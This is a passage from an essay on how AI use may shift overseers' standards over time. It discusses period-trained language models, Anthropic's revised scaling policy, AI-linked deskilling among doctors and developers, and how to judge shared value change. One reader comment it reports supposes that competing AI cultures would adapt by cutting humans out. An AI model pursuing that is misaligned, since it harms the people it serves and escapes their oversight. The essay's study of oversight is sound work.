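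Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on text written up to a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a Polish corpus from before 1918, surveys many of these models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their own, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Model | Where its training text ends | What it learned from |
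|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens of English |
| Ranke-4B | several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens of English |
| ChronoGPT | every year from 1999 to 2024 | text available by each date |
| TiMaGPT | twelve dates from 2011 to 2022 | Wikipedia and news |

For AI oversight, the most useful training cutoff would be shortly before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. TiMaGPT and ChronoGPT come close, but they are designed for forecasting without knowledge of the future. TiMaGPT's models are the size of the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, and would probably struggle with a purchasing case.

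The earlier models are hard to apply to questions about AI. Talkie's training text predates computers, so an auditor could not usefully ask it whether a software agent should change suppliers. The auditor could ask instead whether a clerk may change suppliers without telling the owner. But this assumes that the agent and the clerk are alike, and people's views on that may be part of what has drifted. A model with a later cut-off would be easier to question, but its training text would contain more of the influence that the anchor is supposed to exclude.

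Later text can get past even an early cut-off, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still reached the model, although they tried to filter out everything written after 1930.

The later stages of training can also bring in modern standards. To make Talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides from the period. They then trained it on judgements by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current Anthropic model, of how well it followed instructions. They concede that this inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot. The researchers hope that period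 models will eventually be able to do the judging.

Even a perfectly sealed model could reflect only what survives in writing. Varnum told Scientific American that few people in most past societies could write, and that the surviving texts come mostly from educated elites. He suggested weighting the models' answers to compensate, or checking them against other historical evidence. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper on using these models as evidence, argues that the models describe the surviving archive and do not simulate past minds or populations. Text from 2021 has the same problem, though less severely, because people who post about automation online are not a representative sample of those who supervise it.

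The person who writes the questions also influences the answers. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in Britain and the United States a short session with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants predicted whether their model would call situations good or bad, and why. One situation was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. The researchers chose 12 situations from about 420 old survey questions and rewrote them as unfinished sentences. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly and kept one that was coherent, short and possible to guess, preferring the position the model took most often. The choices of situations, wording and answers were reasonable, but people living in 2026 made all of them.

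Before the session, participants thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Surveys over recent decades give little support for such a decline, so the belief is closer to a memory illusion than to a shifting baseline. Participants who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to the modern model lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

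Yakura and colleagues caution that Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as cut-off date, and that they measured the effect only minutes later. They also found little evidence that Talkie made people reconsider their own values. Encountering an old standard can evidently lower people's opinion of the past without changing their opinion of themselves. Overseers who consulted a model from 2021 might likewise conclude mainly that people in 2021 were naive about agents.

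A fairer comparison would use models that differ only in their training text. Levine and colleagues have already built a modern counterpart to Talkie, with the same design but trained on web text. With one such model for each year, a researcher could ask them all the same question about an agent and see when the answers began to change. This would show a change in what people wrote, but showing a change in what overseers accept would still require separate evidence.

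The models are also weak at present. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well language models represent the past, found that recent modern models scored above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling gaps in period texts. Talkie struggled even to fill gaps, though it wrote new passages better than some modern models. So the models that know the most about the past are contaminated by modern text, and it is harder to get a clear answer from the models that are better isolated from it.

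*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) offers another baseline, taken from an early commercial model, for judging how later training changed the values in such models. The researchers asked a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had not yet had much training in how to behave, to summarise texts from different cultures. The summaries often replaced the values in the original. For example, Australia's gun policy became a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel became a call for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations documents kept the original values better, perhaps because many countries had agreed on the wording.

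GPT-3's saved outputs are a baseline for models, not for people, and even that baseline has gaps. More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the answers had improved markedly between their first round of tests in June 2021 and their second in July, so the model may have changed while they were studying it. The original model no longer exists, and later researchers have only the outputs that somebody saved. Anyone who wants to use a model as an anchor has to keep a copy of it, which customers of a commercial service usually cannot do.

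### A pledge that its keepers could change

Organisations also store judgement as written thresholds, which set out in advance what they will do if something crosses a line. This is appealing because people can decide calmly what they will do later under pressure. The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

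On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that one-sided commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a brief that summarises an interview in TIME magazine. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises instead to publish safety roadmaps, and risk reports every three to six months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

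*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, defends the change. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer expects some readers to be upset, and concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

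The news site Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". The obvious objection to Anthropic's reason is that a pledge to pause has to withstand competition. A company with no competitors would lose little by pausing, so a pledge that lapses when rivals press on gives the least protection when people need it most. Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to others who take less care. Both points can be true, since a pledge may be worthless if the company drops it under competitive pressure, yet keeping it may do harm.

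The 2023 policy does well on relevance, because it concerned the same decision that the company later faced. It does less well on legibility, because someone has to judge whether protections are adequate, much as the purchasing team has to judge which actions are "significant". It failed on custody, although Anthropic announced the revision, the press covered it the same day, and the old text is still available. Anthropic's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller updates but none for version 3.0, perhaps because so much of the text was new.

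Keeping the old versions preserves part of the anchor's value. Anyone can compare the current policy with the 2023 version and see that the pause is gone, which would be impossible with an unwritten standard. But this works only if readers go back to the first version. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them since February. The number of versions does not show whether the later changes loosened or tightened the policy, but a reader who compared each version only with the one before it could miss the overall direction.

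The purchasing company could guard against this with its own spending limits, which are easier to read because they are numbers. It could require its board, rather than the purchasing team, to approve each increase, and it could show every proposed limit beside the first one. If the limit rose by a quarter each year, as in the earlier example, the board would see the tenth request as a rise from £100 to £931, as well as a rise from £745. The board members would still have to decide whether £931 was too much, and they would have spent the same ten years getting used to agents.

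## Anchors in outcomes, formal checks and less exposed people

Control items, archives and written pledges record past judgements, which people today have to interpret. Outcomes and formal checks, such as whether a delivery arrived or a program passed its test, do not consist of anyone's opinion. A company can also consult people who are less influenced by AI than its own staff are. The tests of isolation, legibility, relevance and custody apply to these anchors too, and outcomes do best on the tests where stored judgements did worst.

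### Outcomes, forecasts and proofs

Suppose the purchasing company asks its overseers and its panel how many of every hundred unapproved orders the agent places will go wrong in the coming year. Both groups say two, but at the end of the year the accounts show six. Comparing the groups with each other reveals no error, while comparing either with the accounts shows that both were too optimistic by four orders in a hundred. If the company settled in advance what counts as going wrong, people's growing comfort with agents cannot change the count.

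Proofs and automatic tests resist drift for a similar reason. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from rules that are the same in the fifth year as in the first. If engineers prove that the payment software cannot release more than £100 without a buyer's code, the proof stays valid however relaxed the buyers become. Tests are weaker because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try, but anyone can rerun them, and a recruit will get the same result as a veteran.

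None of this helps the company decide whether £100 was the right limit. A proof shows that software matches its specification, and people write the specification. If they forgot to include promises to pay later, the agent can sign a two-year contract without breaking the proven limit.

The accounts also give no guidance on values. Suppose the agent saves £40,000 by changing suppliers, and a small local firm closes after losing the orders. The closure appears in the accounts only if somebody thought it worth recording. First-year overseers might have called it a serious harm, while fifth-year overseers call it ordinary business. The two groups could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the agent did well.

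The outcomes that are hardest to redefine are often the slowest to arrive. People can usually agree on whether someone has died, but a company may run an AI agent for years before the agent contributes to a death. Organisations therefore use earlier signs as substitutes, and bowel cancer screening has a well-established one.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

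*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen with a green box. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later carried out while it was off. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

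Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025) reports that the clinics collected the data to find out whether the AI worked, and that Romańczyk and his colleagues found the fall when they reanalysed the data. "We were quite surprised," said Romańczyk, who practises at one of the centres. He suspects that doctors are subconsciously waiting for the green box. The study did not ask the 19 doctors whether they had noticed a change in themselves.

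An auditor who compared the doctors only with one another could easily have missed the fall. Before the AI arrived, the five women found adenomas in 37.5% of their examinations and the 14 men in 25.2%. Afterwards the rate was 22.4% for both groups, so the later figures alone would have shown no difference between them. The groups are small, and part of the convergence may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

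The trial's comparison would not have shown the decline either. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the system on and 22.4% with it off, so it seemed to add about 3 percentage points. Yet even with the AI, they did no better than they had done alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using AI. That use may still have affected them on days when the system was off.

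Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, doubts that doctors could lose a skill in three months after building it up over decades. He told NPR that differences between the patients, such as age, might explain the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59.

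Other changes in the patients are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Hulleman also pointed out that nobody knows how many growths there were to find. Unlike a control item, which stays the same, a detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Hospitals could get closer to a control item by showing doctors the same recorded examinations at intervals.

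The main evidence on the other side is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The detection rate of the six experienced doctors fell from 28.3% before the period to 27.2% after it, while that of the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

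Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also used a different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. The doctors estimated the size themselves, using an instrument as a guide, so a doctor whose idea of 5 millimetres shifted would get a different score without finding any more or fewer growths. The Polish measure is the better anchor because it requires a laboratory to confirm what the growth is, although the Norwegian study included more examinations and followed the doctors forward in time.

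A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection rates did not fall over three years of AI use. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

Other critics accept the Polish figures but dispute what they mean. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, describe the change as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI fails or misleads them, and they recommend auditing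 performance separately with and without AI.

The choice of outcome also affects whether a decline appears. In the Polish study, doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). A hospital that counted only those would have seen no decline. Budzyń and colleagues left out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth, to match earlier research, although a Dutch study has linked how often doctors detect them to later cancers. Each of these counts is reasonably resistant to drift, but doctors have to choose between them.

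In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. But according to the times they logged for each task, the work had taken 19% longer with AI.

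Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. A company that checked the developers' impression against either group's prediction would have wrongly confirmed it. This is the closest example here to the failure that common-mode drift would cause. Timing the work revealed the mistake about speed, but it could not measure whether the developers had become more willing to accept poor code.

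Becker and colleagues also had the developers define each task before the coin flip, to avoid a weakness in earlier studies. Those studies had measured output by lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for example by writing wordier code. The purchasing company would need a similar precaution if it counted errors per order, because an agent that began splitting each order into three could lower the rate without making fewer errors.

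### Counting the winters when the lake froze

Even a record that resists drift is of little use if its readers don't notice the change it shows. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 under a slightly different title) tested whether the form of a record affects how large a change looks.

Researchers told 799 Americans about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature graph.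 They also thought the temperature had changed more.

A second experiment, with 398 people, investigated the reason. The researchers generated both kinds of data with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift. But 73% of those who saw the lake data thought they could see a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. A statistical model that looked for such points showed the same tendency. The model can treat a gradual rise in temperature as ordinary year-to-year scatter, whereas a run of winters without ice looks like a new state. Real data from five lakes gave a similar result, with ratings of 7.8 for ice and 6.7 for temperature.

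The purchasing company could use this when it reports its overseers' scores. Suppose it keeps 20 control items, each describing something an agent might do without asking, and counts a score above 50 as allowing the action. It could report that the average score rose from 34 to 46, or that the overseers would have let the agent do 4 of the 20 things in the first year and would now let it do 11. With the second report, a board member could ask about each of the seven decisions that changed.

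But the sudden shift that people saw in the lake data was an illusion. If a steady rise carries several items over the line in the same year, managers may blame something that happened that year, such as the arrival of a new supervisor. Counting crossings also hides any movement that stays on one side of the line. An item whose score goes from 5 to 45 never crosses 50, and once a lake has stopped freezing, its freeze record can't show further warming. The company should therefore keep the underlying scores beside the counts, and perhaps draw a second line at 25.

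Someone still has to choose the threshold, and moving it to 60 would remove most of the change from the report. An outside auditor would be a better choice than the team to control the threshold.

Liu and colleagues note that their participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, while people live through a change one year at a time. A manager who receives only this year's count and last year's is more like someone living beside the lake than like a participant. Each report would have to show every year since the first to give readers the view the participants had.

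### People who use AI less

Outcomes like a company's accounts can't settle questions of value, such as whether to let software sign a contract unsupervised. The company may therefore still want to know what people think, and prefer to ask people whose standards AI has changed less. They might belong to a religious community that keeps AI out, speak a language that assistants handle badly, or not care for chatbots.

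People with little exposure to AI are only partly isolated from it. A farmer in a community without computers still sells to a wholesaler whose staff use AI. The company also has to explain to the farmer what an agent is, and whoever writes the explanation has present-day assumptions about AI. If the leaflet compares an agent to a trusted clerk, the farmer's answers will be about trusted clerks rather than agents. People who avoid AI may also judge agents by what they heard years ago, much as former residents in Harbin knew the old town better than the new one.

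Comparing countries brings in other differences, such as law, income and trust in business, and translators may not find words that carry the same sense of "acceptable" in both languages. Anchoring vignettes can correct for some of this. Comparing how much each country's answers have changed, instead of the answers themselves, also helps, because a difference that was there from the start cannot explain a change. If acceptance of unsupervised agents rises quickly where AI spreads quickly and slowly where it spreads slowly, AI becomes a more likely cause, though something else, such as online shopping, may have spread at the same pace.

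This comparison doesn't require a country free of AI. Researchers can rank countries, workplaces or individuals by exposure and check whether standards shift with exposure, which extends the two-panel test from the drift model. But people largely choose their own exposure. People who already trust software will probably use more of it, so heavy users would be more permissive than light users even if AI had changed nobody's mind.

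An interruption that users did not choose is more informative. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. That is far too short to reveal a drift that takes years. Speakers of a language that assistants handled poorly until a known date might provide a longer natural experiment.

People's unwillingness to work without AI has already damaged one comparison. METR (2026), the AI research organisation that ran the programmers' trial, began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It again chose at random which of their tasks they could use AI for. This time more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer likened working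 without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

In the new data, AI appeared to make the original developers 18% faster and the newcomers 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the most enthusiastic users and the tasks best suited to AI were missing. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

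The same kind of selection could distort a reference panel even if no member's judgment changes. Suppose the company recruits 100 people who do not use AI. Half of them give a supplier case a score of 20 and half give it 40, so the average is 30. Over five years, 40 people from the more relaxed half take up AI and leave the panel. The 60 who remain average about 23. The panel appears to have become about 7 points stricter, and the company overestimates its overseers' drift by the same amount. It can avoid this error by comparing the remaining members only with their own earlier scores. But it cannot find out how the 40 who left would score the case now if they had never used AI.

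The company could pay people to stay away from AI, but that raises an ethical question that has already come up in medicine. The Polish centres could assign patients to examinations without AI because examinations with and without it were both routine care. That justification weakens if AI clearly helps patients. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers considered whether withholding AI might disadvantage patients and doctors. They noted that several randomised trials had found better detection with AI, while many observational studies had found no benefit. They also said their own study offered hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

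A panel member risks less than a patient, but could still lose a promotion or a job by going five years without AI. Relying on communities that lack AI because they are poor would be worse, since companies would then benefit if those communities stayed that way. Paying people who already avoid AI by choice, and letting them leave whenever they like, is easier to defend, though the company would have to accept that they are an unusual group.

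Shorter breaks from AI are less demanding. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods when doctors work with the AI off, so that they keep their unaided skills. The Polish results are a reason not to treat someone on such a break as unexposed.

The supply of people less exposed to AI will also shrink as AI spreads. A company that wants their judgement in ten years would do well to record it now, along with their reasons. Staff who read that record later could still misinterpret it, because their own standards may have shifted.

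### Limiting how fast the rules can change

A company that cannot determine the right standard can still limit how fast its standard moves. Suppose it sets an agent's permissions from its overseers' average score, so that the agent needs fewer approvals as the score rises. The company lets the figure it uses rise by at most 3 points a year. If the overseers' average climbs from 30 by 5 points a year, it reaches 55 after five years, but the figure used to set permissions reaches only 45.

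The delay gives bad results time to appear. If mistakes take two years to show up in the accounts, the company has moved at most 6 points beyond what its evidence covers, compared with 10 without the limit. The limit works even if nobody knows which score is right.

If the shared drift is slow enough, though, the limit never takes effect. Overseers who drift by 2.5 points a year stay under a cap of 3, and after ten years they have moved 25 points without breaking any rule. When the drift is faster than the cap, the agent's permissions still reach 55, but a little over three years later than they would have without it. To limit the distance as well as the speed, the company could require a board decision for any figure more than 10 points from the first-year one. That again requires a fixed reference, and somebody outside the team to look after it.

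A rate limit could even make drift harder to notice. In the research on weather tweets, people judged change against recent years, and Liu's participants saw a smaller effect when the data changed smoothly. A rise of 25 points in steps of 3 takes nine steps, and no single step may seem worth disputing. The company could instead allow changes only every five years and compare each proposal with the original rule. A proposed jump from 30 to 55 would probably start a dispute. The drawback is that sensible changes would wait for years, and a mistaken jump would do all its damage at once.

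The limit also applies only to the company's written rules. The word "significant" can come to cover fewer actions without anybody proposing an amendment, and overseers who think the permissions are 10 points too strict have a reason to read them loosely. If the company exempts stricter rules from the limit so that it can react quickly to an accident, it could tighten the rules in a day because of a false alarm and then need years to loosen them again.

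The anchors that resist drift best tend to have least to do with values, so a company would need to combine several of them.

| Anchor | Resistance to drift | Ease of reading | Relevance to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and losses | High, if definitions stay fixed | High for deaths, lower for injuries and losses | Low, since people choose which to count and how to weigh them |
| Early signs, such as detection rates | Medium, because the cases change too | Medium | Low |
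| Resolved forecasts | High | High, if the terms were clear | Low, since they test beliefs |
| Proofs and automatic tests | Very high | High for the result, lower for what it covers | Very low |
| Counts of crossings of a fixed line | Medium, if someone else keeps the line | High, but they make change look sudden | High when they count judgements |
| Communities with little AI use | Medium and falling | Low, because agents need explaining | High |
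| Comparisons across countries and languages | Medium | Low | High |
| Groups ranked by exposure | Medium, if exposure really differs | Low, because people choose their exposure | High |
| Limits on yearly change | Low, since they only slow it | High | None by themselves |

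## Whether a change that everyone shares is an error

The purchasing company could set up a good anchor and learn for certain that its overseers' standard rose by 25 points and that the panel's rose with it. It would still have to decide whether the rise was a mistake. The argument that common-mode drift is dangerous has four premises:

1. The standards by which people judge AI systems will move over the coming years.
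2. AI will be a main cause, and will move overseers and their comparison groups in the same direction.
3. The movement will not be one that people should endorse.
4. An anchor could show the movement where a comparison between people would miss it.

If all four are true, organisations that check their overseers only against other people will miss a serious mistake, and they should start building anchors while some people still hold the old standards.

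Few people would dispute that standards will change, since people in almost every society judge some things differently from their grandparents. We can use anchors to detect these changes, though every kind of anchor has weaknesses. AI's role is less certain, because nobody has yet shown that AI has changed the moral standards of a whole population. People disagree most about whether to endorse the new standards.

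### How much AI adds to ordinary drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI makes value drift much worse, because human culture is already flexible enough to produce a very wide range of values. In a passage included in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by the user bgarfinkel, he says he expects machines to outcompete people for jobs. He argues that machines could in principle hold any values at all, but that in the shorter run they will take on roles people once filled, which would presumably keep their values fairly close to human ones. He grants that AI may speed up change.

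History gives his view some support. bgarfinkel points out that nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. bgarfinkel argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong, so it is unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make humanity lose control of it. One participant replied that even if humanity has never had such control, it could still lose the chance to gain it.

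However, bgarfinkel rejects Hanson's conclusion about AI, arguing that anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values has good reason to focus on AI. Human biology strongly favours certain values, and AI systems need not share that bias. This argument is about the values of AI systems. Biology would still limit how far their human overseers' values could move, but those limits are wide, and biology does not determine how much a purchasing agent should spend without asking.

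The participants also disagreed about what changes values. One gave the example of vegetarianism, which has long been much more common in India than in southern China, although the two have fairly similar climates and crops. This suggests that ideas can matter on their own. bgarfinkel accepted that such differences can last for centuries but thought technology and economic change had mattered more over long periods. He roughly estimated that, without them, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from one of 10,000 BC as it did. If the same is true of AI, overseers' standards may change mainly because agents have become cheap and common, and hardly at all because of what AI systems tell them.

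Hanson is nevertheless very worried about drift in general. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he called it "a really big fundamental problem". He thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and he applies the same idea to cultures. Over the last few centuries many cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war put less pressure on those that remain, so harmful customs can spread with little to stop them.

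This resembles the problem with comparative safeguards, but on a global scale. When there were many separate cultures, people could recognise a harmful custom in one by comparing it with its neighbours. If every culture adopts the custom, people can no longer make that comparison.

In his blog post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift*, Hanson suggests that AI might even help, because capitalist competition among AI systems could drive cultural evolution strongly enough to end the drift. He fears that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. One reader asked why anyone would want "more adaptive" AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Another pointed out that "adaptive" could describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have more children, or an AI that earns more for its owner. That objection matters for overseers too, because beating competitors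 shows that an agent is profitable but doesn't settle whether it should sign contracts alone.

The best reply to Hanson's doubts about AI is that the speed of AI-driven change would amplify value drift. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* makes this point, and adds that drift would remain a concern even if AI systems were as well aligned as people are. Suppose the harm from a new custom takes ten years to become obvious. By then, a society whose norms move 1 point a year in the wrong direction has moved 10 points, while one whose norms move 5 points a year has moved 50.

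AI could also make people less alike, in which case an ordinary comparison between them would show the drift. A commenter on *The End of Culture*, another post on Hanson's blog, argues that AI did not start the break-up of shared culture but may intensify it by giving everyone personalised media.

The case for anchors holds whether or not AI is the main cause of the change, because a comparison between two groups hides any movement they share. AI's role matters more when people decide whether to endorse the change, because if AI contributed to it, the systems being judged would have helped to set the standard.

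### Three answers to whether it is a mistake

One answer is that values are only what people hold, so a change that everyone shares breaks no standard. In its favour, the first-year overseers formed their judgement in a particular time and place, just as today's did. Anyone who says the team's standard has slipped is measuring it against the first-year standard, and being first is no reason to prefer it. This answer still allows for mistakes of fact. If overseers accept more because they believe the agent gets one order in a thousand wrong, and the accounts show one in fifty, they are mistaken by their own standard.

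But there is still reason to worry even if this answer is right. Someone who thinks today that software should not sign contracts alone can want to prevent a future in which everyone disagrees with them, without believing in any standard above human ones. They can act on their own values even if the people in that future would not be in error.

Another answer is that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks, so a change that everyone shares can be a mistake or progress. Advocates of this view can point out that hardly anybody describes the abolition of slavery as a change of taste. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences, and mention sociopaths and sadists. If a cruel preference is a bad guide when one person holds it, it's hard to see why it would become a good one when everybody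 does.

Nobody can count moral facts as scientists count fish, so people have to look for them with the same judgement that may have drifted. But they can ask what caused a change. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs to help their ancestors survive and reproduce, so widespread agreement on those beliefs is weak evidence that they are true. Similarly, if overseers accept an agent's independence because years of fluent explanations have accustomed them to it, their agreement is weak evidence that the agent should have it, though they may still be right by luck.

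A third answer is that a change is legitimate if a fair process produced it. People who disagree about what agents may do can often agree about how a standard ought to change. They may agree, for example, that overseers should know the agent's error rate, that objectors should be able to speak, and that the agent's supplier should not secretly write the training slides. They can then judge a change without first knowing the right answer. Großmann discusses a version by Gabriel and Keeling, who propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That definition can drift too, since overseers who have come to regard one click on fifty orders as approval may also come to regard a two-line notice as consultation.

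### Wives and wages, a century later

A historical case is a better test than the purchasing example because people already have a view of how it turned out. In the late 1930s, about four in five Americans told Gallup they disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. A large majority of women disapproved too, and many school boards and companies refused to employ wives. By the 1990s, about four in five Americans approved.

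Suppose somebody had set an anchor in 1926 by recording a panel's scores for this case and its reasons. Nobody was polling the question then, but opinion was probably not much friendlier to working wives than in the 1930s. The anchor would have shown a very large drift by the end of the century. Comparing men and women in any one year would have shown far less, because both groups moved in the same direction. The anchor would have detected the change very well, but an official who took the change as proof of moral decay would have concluded that employers should go on dismissing wives.

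If values are only what people hold, the anchor recorded a difference between two periods, and neither period was mistaken. Most people today want to go further and say that employers wronged the women they dismissed. On this view they can say so, but only by today's standard, and someone in 1926 could condemn the present just as validly by the standard of that time.

If there are moral facts, the anchor most likely preserved a mistake that the public later corrected. The drift would then be progress, and its size would measure how wrong people had been.

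The way the change came about is mixed evidence on whether it was an error. American women had the vote from 1920, and many of them argued for the change, so the people it affected most had some say in it. But employers also wanted clerks, and during the Second World War the government ran publicity campaigns to bring women into the factories, mainly to raise production. A rule that rejected any change promoted by interested parties would have rejected this one.

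Under a looser rule, a change is acceptable if people still endorse it once they know how it came about. Most people who learn about the wartime posters do not conclude that wives should have stayed at home, so the change passes. But the old standard might have passed too, since someone in 1926 could have known how the custom arose and approved of it.

An anchor could also have shown a change that most people now regret. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people it considered "feeble-minded". More than half of the states eventually passed laws allowing forced sterilisation. An anchor from 1877 would probably have shown a large rise in acceptance of the practice, as the 1926 anchor did for working wives, and the size of the rise would not have shown which change was progress. Asking who had a say is more useful here, because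 the people the state sterilised had almost none. The purchasing company could ask the same question. Its overseers and managers have a say in how freely the agent may change suppliers, but the local firm that loses the orders has none.

General approval of a past change is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because people judge past changes by the standards those changes produced. A society that had gone badly wrong would also approve of most of the steps that led there, so the happy example doesn't show that shared changes usually turn out well.

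The 1926 panel's reasons would have been more useful than its scores, as Anna's and Ben's notes were in the supplier case. Some people objected that a working wife took a job from a man with a family to feed. That is partly a claim about how labour markets work, which economists can test. Others thought a wife belonged at home, a view that no employment figures could refute.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

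People's answers to moral questions also vary for no good reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people would not remember them. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

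On average, people changed their answer to the same choice about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This suggests some people's way of deciding was changing, as well as their individual answers.

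The measure of changed answers can't separate a change of mind from carelessness. Someone who completed all five sessions saw each repeated choice ten times. If they chose patient A eight times and patient B twice, their score is 0.8, whether they picked B in the last session after reconsidering or at two random moments when they were tired. The session models only partly help. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to use fewer features over time, while others' decisions seemed to vary at random. Even a switch to fewer features is ambiguous, since one person may have decided that a patient's drinking should not count, while another may have started skipping some of the eight lines.

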